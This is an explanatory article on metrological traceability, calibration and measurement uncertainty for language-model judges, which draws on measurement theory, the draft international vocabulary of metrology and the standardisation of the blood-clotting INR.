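# Calibration traceability and measurement uncertainty for language-model judges

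## What traceability and uncertainty mean, and what a model judge does

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or classify text. It may decide whether an answer is correct, how helpful a reply is on a scale of one to five, or whether a passage is harmful. Developers use judges because they have thousands of outputs to grade and cannot pay people to read them all. Comparisons of AI systems then use these scores, usually as bare percentages. Metrology, the science of measurement, requires anyone who reports a measurement to relate it to a stated reference and give its uncertainty. Whether judges can meet these requirements is unsettled. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the validation of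 such judges among the open questions of AI measurement. It also notes that some benchmark results still appear without error bars or any other expression of uncertainty.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

The metrological ideas are easiest to follow on an ordinary instrument, such as a shop scale. According to NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?*, state and local inspectors in the United States test shop scales by placing known weights on them. These field weights wear and absorb moisture, so the inspectors periodically compare them with working standards in the state or local laboratory. The laboratory compares its working standards with reference weights supplied by NIST, which periodically go back to NIST for comparison with the official kilogram. Delker (2020), in the Sandia National Laboratories course *What is this uncertainty thing, anyway?*, shows the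 same chain with several more sets of weights. Until 2019 the chain ended at a platinum-iridium prototype. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, from which a laboratory can produce a physical mass standard using a Kibble balance.

The measurand is the quantity a measurement is intended to determine. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, notes in its entry for *measurand* that the instrument may respond to a different quantity. For example, a steel rod has a different length at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so if the measurand is its length at 20 °C, a reading taken at 23 °C needs a correction. Similarly, when a customer buys frozen shrimp, the scale weighs the shrimp, ice and plastic tub together. The shop has to subtract the weight of the tub, and inspectors thaw sample packages to check that customers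 aren't charged for the ice.

The weights are measurement standards. JCGM defines a *measurement standard* as a realisation of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and a stated uncertainty, and gives the example of a 1 kg mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. It defines a *reference measurement standard* as a standard that an organisation designates for calibrating its other standards. A state laboratory's reference standards are the weights from NIST.

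JCGM formally defines calibration as two steps. First, the inspector puts a 5-pound weight on the scale, sees 5.02 on the display, and does the same at other loads to establish how readings relate to known values, with an uncertainty on both sides. Second, the inspector uses that relation to convert later readings into results, so that a reading of 5.02 becomes "5.00 pounds, give or take so much". Neither step alters the scale. Turning a screw until the display shows 5.00 is adjustment, which JCGM warns against confusing with calibration in its entry *adjustment of a measuring system*. Calibration has to come before adjustment and usually has to be repeated afterwards. Delker points out that if an instrument turns out to have left its tolerance, every measurement since the last good calibration becomes suspect.

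### Traceability belongs to the result

Under the JCGM definition, which NIST has adopted, metrological traceability is a property of a measurement result. A "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links the result to a reference, and each calibration contributes to the measurement uncertainty. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters), which sets out NIST's policy, stresses that only results can be traceable, not instruments, laboratories or organisations. Owning a scale calibrated at NIST does not by itself make a shop's weighings traceable, since the scale may have drifted or the clerk may have included the container's weight.

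What the provider of a result must document is correspondingly wide:

- the particular property measured, clearly defined;
- the measuring system, completely described;
- the value together with an evaluation of its uncertainty;
- the reference, as it stood when the system was compared with it;
- a programme of checks showing that the system was in order at the relevant times, and another for the reference.

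The burden of supporting the claim lies with the provider, and the user has to assess it.

According to one note to JCGM's entry *metrological traceability*, the reference can be a measurement procedure or a measurement standard as well as the definition of a unit, so a traceability chain need not end in a unit like the kilogram. According to another note, a traceable result may still be mistaken or too uncertain for its purpose. A scale accurate to half a pound could give traceable results that are good enough for sacks of potatoes but not for truffles. In NIST's example, truffles sell for $1,000 a pound, so an error of a hundredth of a pound costs the buyer or seller $10.

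### How uncertainties arise and combine

Error is the difference between the measured value and the true one. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) explains that metrologists do not report error because the true value is generally unknown, so the error is too. They report uncertainty instead, which JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. This wording is disputed, and the vocabulary defines uncertainty as a parameter describing the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the vocabulary's draft fourth edition keeps that older definition because the committee's two working groups could not agree on the new one. In practice, both sides express uncertainty as a standard deviation,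 called the standard uncertainty.

There are two ways to evaluate a standard uncertainty. The first, a Type A evaluation, uses the statistics of repeated readings. If *n* independent readings have standard deviation *s*, the standard uncertainty of their mean is *s*/√*n*. In Delker's example, ten thermocouple readings of lava have a mean of 1,172 °C and a standard deviation of 57 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 57/√10, or 18 °C.

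A Type B evaluation uses other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, earlier data, or experience of how such instruments drift. The labels describe how an uncertainty was evaluated, not its physical cause, so two laboratories may label the same component differently. NIST's *Evaluating uncertainty components* gives rules for converting such information into a standard deviation. If a certificate gives the uncertainty as a stated multiple of the standard deviation, one divides the uncertainty by that multiple. If one knows only that a value lies within ±*a* of the best estimate, the default is to treat every value in the interval as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of *a*/√3.

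Independent standard uncertainties combine by root sum of squares:

u_c = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_N²)

Suppose ten weighings of the same bag scatter with a standard deviation of 0.006 pound, the scale may have drifted by up to 0.005 pound either way since its inspection, and the field weights are certified to ±0.001 pound at two standard deviations. The three components are 0.006/√10 = 0.0019, 0.005/√3 = 0.0029 and 0.001/2 = 0.0005, which combine to 0.0035 pound. Multiplying by a coverage factor of 2 gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.007 pound, or $7 a bag either way for the truffle buyer. The resulting interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

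Squaring lets the largest component dominate. The certificate hardly matters here, and more weighings would help little. A thousand instead of ten would reduce the total only to 0.0029, because the drift is the same in all of them. Delker makes this point to students who expect an enormous number of readings to eliminate uncertainty. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Components of 3 and 4 combine to 5 if they are independent, but to 7 if the two errors always move together. Piano gives the version with covariance terms for such cases. If the result is calculated from its inputs by a formula, each component first has to be multiplied by the sensitivity of the result to that input.

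The same arithmetic explains why uncertainty grows along the chain from the kilogram to the shop. If each of four comparisons adds an independent uncertainty of the same size, the last weight has twice that uncertainty. Leaving out a link's contribution makes the stated uncertainty too small, and JCGM warns in its guide that omitting a source that matters can break the traceability chain.

### What happens inside a judge

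A model judge uses software in place of a scale. This does not in itself rule out measurement, since JCGM's guide counts computational processes as measurement and allows the measured property to belong to a virtual object.

A model judge's input contains the text to be graded, a rubric (written instructions on what earns which verdict), usually the question that the text answers, and sometimes a reference answer for comparison. A prompt template fixes the wording and order of these pieces. The model reads the input as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. Decoding settings such as temperature control the selection. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the most probable token each time. At higher temperatures it draws at random, favoring likelier tokens, so the same answer can pass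 on one run and fail on the next. Many judges write out some reasoning before they reach a verdict.

A parser, which is ordinary code, then searches the output for the verdict and turns it into a label such as "pass" or a score such as 4. Models do not always keep to the format. If the verdict reads "mostly correct" where the parser expects yes or no, the evaluator must count it as a failure, ask again or drop the item, and that choice affects the final number. The model checkpoint, the template, the rubric, the decoding settings and the software that serves the model also affect it. All of these make up the judge configuration, which corresponds to the scale more than the model named in the report does.

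The last step is to average the judge's outputs. Pass-or-fail labels give a pass rate, the number of passes divided by the number of items. Scores give a mean rating, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. For a win rate, the judge compares two systems' answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the rate is the share of comparisons a system wins. Careful evaluators run each pair in both orders, in case the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

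A pass rate is based on a count. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells, and who might report 63 give or take 8. It is true but unhelpful to say that the 63 is traceable to the number one. Besides the whole numbers, counting needs a second standard for what qualifies as a neutrophil, perhaps a varied collection of images with a list of identifying features. A judge's count of 63 passes out of 100 likewise needs a standard for what qualifies as "correct" or "harmful". Metrologists disagree about whether such classification is measurement, since JCGM's entry *measurement* excludes nominal properties (classes without order), while Possolo and colleagues include them.

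The usual error bar on a pass rate covers little of this. If a judge passes 150 of 200 answers, and those answers are an independent random sample, the Type A standard uncertainty of the 75% pass rate is √(0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 3 percentage points. This uncertainty reflects which answers were sampled. Grading 20,000 answers would reduce it to 0.3 points, but a judge that passes 10% of wrong answers would keep doing so, just as the drifted scale keeps reading high. Measuring that effect requires items whose correct labels are known from another source, and correcting pass rates starts with that measurement.

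### Three uses of the word "calibration"

In November 2025, a JCGM working group held a workshop on artificial intelligence and measurement uncertainty. One conclusion, recorded in the January 2026 minutes, was that the two communities need shared terminology. The word "calibration" illustrates the need, because a team that says it calibrated its judge may have done any of three things.

To calibrate the judge in the metrological sense, the team froze its configuration, ran it on items with reference labels, and recorded how its verdicts relate to those labels. For a pass-or-fail judge, two numbers describe this relation. Sensitivity is the share of truly passing items that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly failing items that it fails. Both need uncertainties, because the set of items is finite and its labels may be wrong.

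In statistics and machine learning, calibration usually means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of the answers to which a judge assigns an 80% probability of being correct, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level. Calibration in this sense is a desirable property of the judge's probabilities, whereas in metrology it is a procedure that a person carries out on an instrument, whether the instrument is good or bad. Good calibration in the statistical sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a judge to be useful. If a system answers correctly 75% of the time, a judge that assigns 75% to every answer has perfectly calibrated probabilities but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another judge may assign 99% to answers that are correct only 80% of the time. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, but its readings are usable once somebody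 has established, with a stated uncertainty, that 99% corresponds to 80%.

The third use covers tuning, in which people rewrite the prompt or the rubric until the judge agrees with human graders. Metrologists call this adjustment. Suppose a team's judge agrees with its human labels on 78 answers out of 100, and the team rewrites the rubric a dozen times and keeps the version that agrees on 90. The 78 describes a configuration that nobody will use again, and the 90 is probably too high because the team chose that version based on those same answers. Like the scale after its screw was turned, the adjusted judge still needs calibrating, on answers that weren't used to choose the rubric.

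Suppose somebody has done all of this carefully and publishes a pass rate of 75%. A metrologist would ask what reference that number is related to, through what chain of calibrations, and with what uncertainty. These questions apply to the number, not to the judge or the laboratory that produced it.

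## Whether meaning-related properties can be measured

Asking for the reference, chain and uncertainty behind a pass rate assumes that there is something to measure. This is obvious for a tub of shrimp, but less so for correctness, helpfulness and harmfulness, which depend on what a text means to a reader. Scientists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether such properties can be measured, mainly in debates over sensations, abilities and attitudes. Their arguments apply fairly directly to language-model judges, because a 1-to-5 rubric is a psychologist's rating scale with a language model as the rater.

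### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee of physicists and psychologists to consider whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. Its members still disagreed eight years later. The physicist Norman Campbell thought that measurement ultimately rests on operations like laying two rods end to end, which shows that their lengths add up, and nobody had found a similar operation for sensations. S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had discussed, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by defining measurement much more broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale, and the type determines which calculations make sense.

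Stevens distinguished four types of measurement scale. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) review them from a metrological perspective in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* and list the statistics that suit each.

| Scale | Example | What one can compare | Relabelling that loses nothing | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Blood group | Same or different | Any that keeps the classes apart | Mode |
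| Ordinal | Stage of cancer | Also higher or lower | Any that keeps the order | Median |
| Interval | Calendar year | Also differences | A new zero and a new unit | Mean |
| Ratio | Mass | Also ratios | A new unit | Mean |

The fourth column provides a test of whether a statement about scale values is meaningful. The statement must stay true under every relabelling that loses no information. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails for Celsius temperatures of 20 and 10, because in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50. "Today is warmer than yesterday" passes. On an ordinal scale, even comparisons of differences fail. Bilson and colleagues note that the step in severity from stage I to stage II of a cancer is not the same as the step from stage III to stage IV.

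### What the numbers have to mirror

Under Stevens's definition, a judge that follows the instruction "Give each answer a number from 1 to 5 according to this rubric" is measuring, whatever the answers are like, because the instruction is a rule. The representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (from 1971), also requires the numbers to reflect observable, testable relations between the objects.

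Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the condition to AI systems. One starts from a set of systems and an observable relation, "is at least as capable as". A scale is a function φ that gives each system a number, such that

*a* is at least as capable as *b* exactly when φ(*a*) ≥ φ(*b*).

Such a function exists only if the relation obeys certain axioms, including transitivity. Suppose a judge prefers system A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. A leaderboard would still display three scores, because software can average any set of verdicts.

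Transitivity and the comparability of every pair together give only an order. Getting meaningful differences without Campbell's end-to-end operation requires additive conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. They showed that one can derive differences from an order if the objects vary in two respects at once.

Suppose graders compare answers that vary in accuracy and clarity, each at a low, medium or high level. Starting from an answer that is low in both, they find that raising clarity to medium improves it more than raising accuracy to medium. Starting from an answer that is medium in both, they again find that a step up in clarity helps more than a step up in accuracy. If overall quality is the sum of an amount *f* for accuracy and an amount *g* for clarity, these two findings are

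*f*₁ + *g*₂ > *f*₂ + *g*₁ and *f*₂ + *g*₃ > *f*₃ + *g*₂.

Adding the inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides gives *f*₁ + *g*₃ > *f*₃ + *g*₁. The graders must therefore prefer the very clear, inaccurate answer to the very accurate, unclear one. If they prefer the accurate one, no values assigned to accuracy and clarity can be added to reproduce their ranking.

This condition is called double cancellation. Luce and Tukey proved that if an order satisfies it and a few other conditions, then suitable amounts exist, and only their zero and unit are arbitrary. The amounts therefore form an interval scale, even though the graders only said which of two answers was better. One of the other conditions is that the better of two accuracy levels is better at every level of clarity.

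The test is demanding because it requires evaluators to produce answers that are equally clear at different levels of accuracy, collect many comparisons, and decide whether a violated inequality is a real failure or a grader's mistake. Evaluators who average ratings rarely attempt anything similar. Perrier criticizes AI evaluation in general for seldom engaging with modern measurement theory, and likens the result to a Wild West of practices that cannot be compared with one another.

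### Michell's and Uher's objections

The psychologist Joel Michell made the same complaint about his own discipline in *Measurement in Psychology* (1999). He distinguishes the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is quantitative, meaning that its levels add up as lengths do, from the instrumental task of building a procedure to measure it. According to Michell, psychologists went straight to the instrumental task. They wrote tests, summed the scores and assumed that the totals measured something, and Stevens's definition let them call this measurement without checking whether the attribute was quantitative. Conjoint measurement later gave them a way to do the scientific task, but few used it. Michell considers it an open empirical question whether psychological attributes are quantitative, and he objects that psychologists acted as if they had already answered it.

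Michell rejects the common inference that if things can be ordered, as answers can by helpfulness, they must differ in some quantity. Suppose a rubric gives 1 to an answer with a dangerous error, 2 to one with a harmless error, 3 to a correct but incomplete answer, 4 to a complete one, and 5 to one that is complete and well organised. Everyone can agree on this order, but it is unclear what it would mean for the step from 1 to 2, which removes a danger, to equal the step from 4 to 5, which improves the layout. There may be no fact about how far apart the five levels are.

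In *Measurement in metrology, psychology and social sciences* (2020), Jana Uher argues that measurement requires two kinds of traceability and that rating scales provide neither. Data generation traceability requires documented steps that lead from the result back to the property in the object studied. Numerical traceability requires that the number get its meaning from a known reference quantity, as "5 kilograms" does. Two raters who tick "4" for helpfulness may have understood the word differently and compared the answer with different things. The form's designer chose the number 4 before anybody rated anything.

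A model judge is in one respect easier to trace than a human rater, because an engineer with access to the model can log every operation between the input text and the output "4". But the log would not show whether the output depended on helpfulness rather than length or tone. Calibration partly avoids this problem, since an inspector can calibrate a shop scale without knowing how its sensor works. For a judge, however, the reference values usually come from people applying the same rubric, and Uher's objection applies to those people too. The objection therefore applies mainly to the human labels at the top of the calibration chain, and much less to the model at the bottom.

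### Two replies

Followers of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch say that they do test whether an attribute is quantitative. Rasch published a model of test results in 1960 in which the outcome depends only on the difference between a person's ability θ and a question's difficulty δ. If *P* is the probability of a correct answer, then

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ − δ.

An AI system can take the person's place in the model. Suppose system A's ability is one unit above system B's. On a question that B has a 50% chance of passing, A has a 73% chance. On a harder question that B has a 10% chance of passing, A has a 23% chance. The gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to 13, but the difference in log-odds, the left-hand side of the equation, is 1 both times. If the model holds, comparisons between systems don't depend on the choice of questions, just as the comparison of two weights doesn't depend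 on the choice of scale.

The Rasch model may also fail to fit. If system A does better on law and system B on chemistry, no single ability value describes each system, and the analyst has to split the test or give up the scale. Perline, Wright and Wainer argued in 1979 that a test that fits the model is a probabilistic case of Luce and Tukey's additive structure. On that view, Rasch analysts have already been doing Michell's scientific task.

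Michell replied with what he called the Rasch paradox. If chance played no part, each system would pass every question below its ability and fail every question above it, and the results would give only the order of systems and questions. The distances on a Rasch scale therefore come entirely from the randomness in the answers and the S-shaped curve that the model assumes for it. The paradox is that removing this randomness should make the measurement more precise, but it would remove the distances. Good fit shows that the data are compatible with a quantity, not that one exists, although even this is more than most evaluators can claim for an average rating. The quantity would also be the ability of a system, because the model does not measure how correct a single answer is.

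In *Measurement Across the Sciences* (2021), the metrologist Luca Mari and the psychometricians Mark Wilson and Andrew Maul doubt that being a quantity is what makes a property measurable. Somebody who guesses a suitcase's weight in kilograms is dealing with a quantity but has not measured it. They distinguish measurement by the trustworthiness of the process, which depends on the degree to which its results are objective and intersubjective. Objective results convey information about the intended property of the object and not about the observer or the surroundings. Intersubjective results mean the same to everybody who uses them, which depends on shared references.

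An evaluator can check a judge for objectivity and intersubjectivity. If a verdict changes when two answers swap places, it depends partly on their position, which counts against objectivity. If two laboratories apply the word "harmful" to different texts, their harm rates lack intersubjectivity. Michell would object that Mari and colleagues have changed the meaning of "measurement", and the dispute is partly about that word. The rest is about arithmetic, where the two sides are closer than they seem, because even a trustworthy process does not turn a ranking into a scale with equal steps.

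### Where metrology's vocabulary draws the line

The third edition of the international vocabulary excludes nominal properties from "measurement". Bilson and colleagues point out that it has no entry for the alternative term, "examination". The word does appear in a note on reference materials, according to which an examination has an uncertainty, but not a measurement uncertainty. The third edition includes ordinal properties in "measurement". Its examples of ordinal quantities include Rockwell hardness and, closer to a judge's rating, abdominal pain on a subjective scale from zero to five.

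The draft fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (ISO/IEC, 2026) went out for voting from 21 April to 14 July 2026. It has a new chapter of 20 entries on nominal properties, most of which come from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories. The entries include examination standard, examination calibration, examination traceability and examination uncertainty, so almost every term in measurement traceability has a counterpart for classification. According to *An overview of the VIM4 2CD* (Mari, 2023), the drafters deliberately mirrored the existing definitions. Measurement is a process of experimentally obtaining values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity, and the definition of examination is the same with "nominal property" in place of "quantity".

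The 2026 draft keeps the existing limit on what counts as measurement. Mari reports that the working group widened "metrology" to the science of measurement and examination in the 2023 draft. After an inquiry among JCGM's member organisations, the 2026 draft returned to the existing definitions of both "measurement" and "metrology". The drafters also reconsidered ordinal properties, whose differences and ratios they describe as undefined, but kept calling them quantities to minimise changes. Counts and ratios of like quantities are also quantities, called "quantities with the unit one". JCGM decided before the vote that, if its members accept the draft, it will consider only editorial comments before publication and keep substantive technical ones for a later edition, so acceptance would leave the limit unchanged.

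Some people in metrology objected to the new chapter. The first draft, of 2021, drew about 2,000 comments, and JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023) records those on the chapter with the working group's replies. One commenter saw no need for separate terms and proposed to define a quantity as a property whose instances one can compare by ratio, order or equivalence. Nominal properties would then be quantities and examination would be measurement, so the chapter would be unnecessary. Another pointed out that analytical chemists already speak of qualitative measurement and understand one another, and argued that new words such as "examinand", the counterpart of "measurand", would only confuse them.

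Other commenters wanted to delete the chapter for the opposite reason. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, argued that nominal properties have nothing to do with the concept of quantity, so examining them does not directly belong to metrology. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation considered the work too immature for a reference document and noted that medical laboratories already use "examination" in another sense. The working group told the first camp that a "nominal quantity" would contradict a century of usage. It told both camps that the scope of measurement was a strategic question it had settled together with JCGM, which explains the outcome but gives no reason of principle for it. Bilson and colleagues describe the community as divided, with NIST and New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory favoring inclusion.

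For judges, the objections to particular entries matter more than the dispute over the word. The first draft defined examination calibration as a process that gives a person or an examining system the capacity to provide values after examining some standards. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) objected that this describes training. The working group removed "examination training" as an alternative name and revised the definition, but kept the entry. The objection was a good one, because under the first wording a developer who puts twenty labelled answers into a judge's prompt would count as calibrating the judge, when this is adjustment.

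IUPAC also objected to a note under which an agreed set of classes could serve as the reference for traceability. It compared this to using the mass scale as the reference instead of the kilogram. In IUPAC's view, the reference for a nominal property must be one or more objects that realise the classes. A rubric is a set of classes with descriptions, so by this argument a verdict cannot be traceable to a rubric alone, and somebody would have to supply texts that are established examples of "harmful" and "not harmful". IUPAC likewise argued that two results are not comparable merely because they use the same system of classes. Two laboratories that type blood must show that they checked their antibodies against the same primary references. Similarly, two judges with the same rubric would need evidence that they were checked against the same reference texts. The working group accepted IUPAC's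 points in part and modified the notes and examples.

The drafters had the most trouble with uncertainty. In 2023 they agreed with commenters that the concept was not yet well enough established for nominal properties to be given an entry, and they defined a "reliability" instead. The 2026 draft has an entry for examination uncertainty, but JCGM kept the definition from the clinical vocabulary because the dispute over defining measurement uncertainty was still unresolved.

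### Verdicts, ratings and rates

In the vocabulary's terms, a judge that labels an answer "correct" or "incorrect" performs an examination. Some pass-or-fail decisions are exceptions because they rest on a quantity. Bilson and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that measures the concentration of mercury in water and compares it with a limit. Checking that an answer has fewer than 200 words is another example. The label "harmful" does not rest on a quantity unless somebody defines one. The probability that the model assigns to the word "harmful" describes the model's output, not a degree of harm in the text. Whether a property is nominal also does not depend on whether it is subjective. When a commenter suggested that nominal properties are the subjective ones, JCGM replied that the two are unrelated.

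A rating from 1 to 5 is an ordinal quantity, so under the draft vocabulary the judge is measuring. This does not make a mean rating meaningful. For example, if system A's answers to two questions score 3 and 3, and system B's score 2 and 5, B leads on the mean by 3.5 to 3. Relabelling the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 preserves their order and changes nothing the judge found out about the answers. However, A's scores become 4 and 4 while B's remain 2 and 5, so A now leads by 4 to 3.5.

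B leads if the step from level 3 to level 5 is larger than the step from level 2 to level 3, and A leads if it is smaller. The ranking therefore depends on the relative sizes of the steps, which an ordinal scale does not define. Even if each system repeated this pattern over 10,000 questions, so that the error bars nearly vanished, the two labellings would still produce different winners.

The order of the levels is sometimes enough to compare two systems' means. If the share of answers that reach each level is at least as large for one system as for the other at every level, its mean is at least as high under every labelling that keeps the order. A third system with scores of 3 and 5 beats A in this way. The check doesn't settle the comparison between A and B, because A has the larger share reaching level 3 (all against half) and B has the larger share reaching level 5 (half against none).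 Publishing these shares lets readers check whether the order is enough. Comparing A and B question by question also uses only the order, and gives a tie with one win each.

Many statisticians would find Stevens's rules about which numbers may be averaged too strict. Frederic Lord made fun of them in 1953 with a story about a professor who computes means of the numbers on football shirts, and whose statistician assures him that the arithmetic works the same wherever the numbers came from. Lord was right that any list of numbers has a mean and that significance tests on it work as usual. The tests can show that two systems' mean labels differ, but the relabelling shows that this difference need not reflect any difference in their answers. A better defence of the mean is that people can set the spacing between labels by convention, but merely numbering a rubric from 1 to 5 doesn't do this.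 A hospital might decide that avoiding one dangerous answer is worth ten improvements in layout and assign points accordingly. The mean would then be an average of a quantity that the hospital defined, much as other fields have built scales by agreement.

Pass rates don't have the relabelling problem. With two classes, any numerical labels that rank "pass" above "fail" put the systems' means in the same order. A pass rate also needs no labels, because it is a ratio of counts. It is therefore a quantity with the unit one, even though the property behind each verdict is nominal. Differences and ratios of pass rates are meaningful, so a system with 80 passing answers out of 100 has twice the pass rate of one with 40. Win rates are quantities in the same way, although they may not be consistent with any ranking, as with A, B and C above.

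Equal differences in pass rate represent equal amounts as long as the pass rate stands for a share of answers. One commenter on the draft vocabulary, drawing on Rasch's model, argued that counted fractions are generally ordinal, because equal differences between them do not represent equal differences in performance. The working group doubted that it had understood the comment and suggested returning to it in the fifth edition. The commenter is right if the evaluator uses the pass rate to measure ability. On the Rasch scale, going from 85% to 95% is an increase of 1.21 units, about three times the increase from 50% to 60%. But if a company wants to know how many of its customers get a wrong answer, a ten-point difference is ten customers in a hundred, whatever the starting rate.

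So Michell's objection applies to mean ratings and to claims about ability, but mostly not to the pass rate when it is treated only as a share of answers. Uher's objection does apply to the pass rate, because someone still has to decide which answers count as correct or harmless, including borderline ones.

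## How other fields made convention-based quantities traceable

People can make such decisions together, write them down and check one another against shared examples. Several fields report traceable results for quantities based on such agreements. The most fully developed case is a medical laboratory test of how fast blood clots. Its traceability chain does not end in a physical unit.

### The blood-clotting ratio

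People who take warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, need regular blood tests so that a doctor can adjust the dose. The laboratory adds a reagent called thromboplastin to the patient's plasma and times the clot. The result in seconds depends on the reagent as well as the patient, because some thromboplastins respond more strongly than others to the effect of the drug. Laboratories therefore convert the time into the international normalized ratio (INR):

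INR = (patient's time / normal time)^ISI

The normal time is the geometric mean of healthy adults' clotting times, which a laboratory can estimate from about 20 people. The exponent, the international sensitivity index (ISI), corrects for the reagent's sensitivity. Suppose a patient's plasma clots in 27 seconds and normal plasma in 12 with a sensitive reagent, whose ISI is 1. The ratio is 2.25, and so is the INR. With a less sensitive reagent, whose ISI is 2, the patient's plasma may clot in 18 seconds and normal plasma in 12. The ratio is then 1.5, and the INR is 1.5², which is also 2.25.

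An INR is therefore the ratio that a reagent with an ISI of 1 would give. The World Health Organization (WHO) anchored the scale by assigning that value to its first reference thromboplastin, and later reagents get their ISI by comparison with earlier ones. If an old reagent (1) and a new one (2) are to give every patient the same INR, their clotting times *t* and normal times *n* must satisfy

ISI₂ × ln(*t*₂/*n*₂) = ISI₁ × ln(*t*₁/*n*₁).

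A plot of ln *t*₁ against ln *t*₂ should then be a straight line with slope ISI₂/ISI₁. Multiplying the slope by the old ISI gives the new one.

WHO's newest reference thromboplastin got its value this way, as van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues report in *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization International Standard* (2026). Eight operators in four European laboratories tested it alongside its predecessor over ten days. Each laboratory used fresh plasma from 20 healthy people and 60 patients, and the operators timed clotting by tilting the tubes by hand. Multiplying the average slope, 0.974, by the old standard's ISI of 1.11 gives the new standard an ISI of 1.08. The operators' individual values ranged from 1.04 to 1.12. WHO adopted the reagent in October 2025.

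The method works only if results from healthy people and patients fall on the same straight line. The researchers checked this by fitting another line to the patients' results alone and recalculating the INRs. The largest difference was 4.6%, and WHO's guidelines accept up to 10%. A reagent that failed this check could not have a meaningful ISI, because no single exponent would convert its clotting times.

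The top of the chain relies on people tilting tubes rather than on an instrument because a reagent's ISI changes with how the clot is detected, and the new standard should last at least 20 years, longer than most commercial instruments. Training probably made the operators more consistent. They had attended workshops on the details of the technique, and the median spread between operators on control plasmas was 3.2%, compared with 6.4% in an earlier study.

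An agreed reference can still drift. WHO used to maintain a human and a rabbit thromboplastin standard, and it calibrated each replacement against both and assigned it the average of the two values. The gap between those values widened with each replacement, although the reagents had probably not deteriorated. For the latest calibration, van der Helm and colleagues used only the human standard. They also cite a survey in which INRs from one commercial reagent shifted by 4.3% after WHO last replaced its standards.

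The same group works out the uncertainty in *Measurement uncertainty of ISO 17511:2020 compliant and globally standardized PT/INR test results* (van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues, 2026). They start from what a doctor can tolerate. For a target INR of 2.5, an error of up to 0.5 is 20%, which allows a standard uncertainty of 10%. They initially allot a third of this to the reference laboratories, a third to the manufacturers and a third to the laboratories that test patients. The relative standard uncertainty at the top of the chain is approximately

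√[(ISI × *u*ₜ)²/*N* + (ISI × *u*ₙ)²/*M* + (ln *R* × *u*_ISI)²],

where *R* is the ratio of the patient's time to the normal time, *u*ₜ and *u*ₙ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of those two times, and *N* and *M* are the numbers of determinations. For a control plasma with an INR of 2.81, the three terms are 0.5%, 1.2% and 2.9%, which combine to 3.2%. This is just inside the 3.3% allowance, and most of it comes from the ISI.

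These figures do not cover a patient's result, because manufacturers and hospitals still have to add their own contributions. The ISI on a reagent's label holds only for particular combinations of reagent and instrument, just as a judge's sensitivity and specificity hold only for a particular configuration. According to *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process*, a laboratory that uses another instrument can recalibrate locally with at least 20 normal and 60 patient samples, but too few do.

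### Where a medical chain may end

The international standard ISO 17511 sets out how medical laboratories establish traceability. In every arrangement it describes, procedures alternate with materials. A reference procedure assigns a value to a calibrator, the calibrator calibrates the manufacturer's procedure, that procedure assigns a value to the next calibrator, and so on down to the patient's sample. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) describes six hierarchies, which differ in what is at the top.

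| Hierarchy | Top of the chain | Traceable to SI units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pure reference material and a reference procedure | Yes |
| 2 | A reference procedure that defines the measurand | Yes |
| 3 | A reference procedure together with one particular calibrator | Yes |
| 4 | An agreed international calibrator and a protocol for its value | No |
| 5 | An international harmonisation protocol | No |
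| 6 | A manufacturer's own reference material | No |

Enzyme activity belongs to the second hierarchy. How fast an enzyme works depends on the reagents and reaction conditions, so laboratories get comparable results only if they use the same ones. The procedure is therefore part of the quantity's definition. The INR comes closest to the fourth hierarchy, with WHO's thromboplastin as the agreed calibrator.

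In the fifth hierarchy, which has no such calibrator, an international body circulates samples among the manufacturers, and each manufacturer works out a correction that brings its results into line with the others'. The correction adds to the uncertainty. In the sixth, a manufacturer's results are traceable only to a material that it chose itself. The manufacturer must still specify the measurand, document how it assigned the values and explain how it will carry them over to the next batch.

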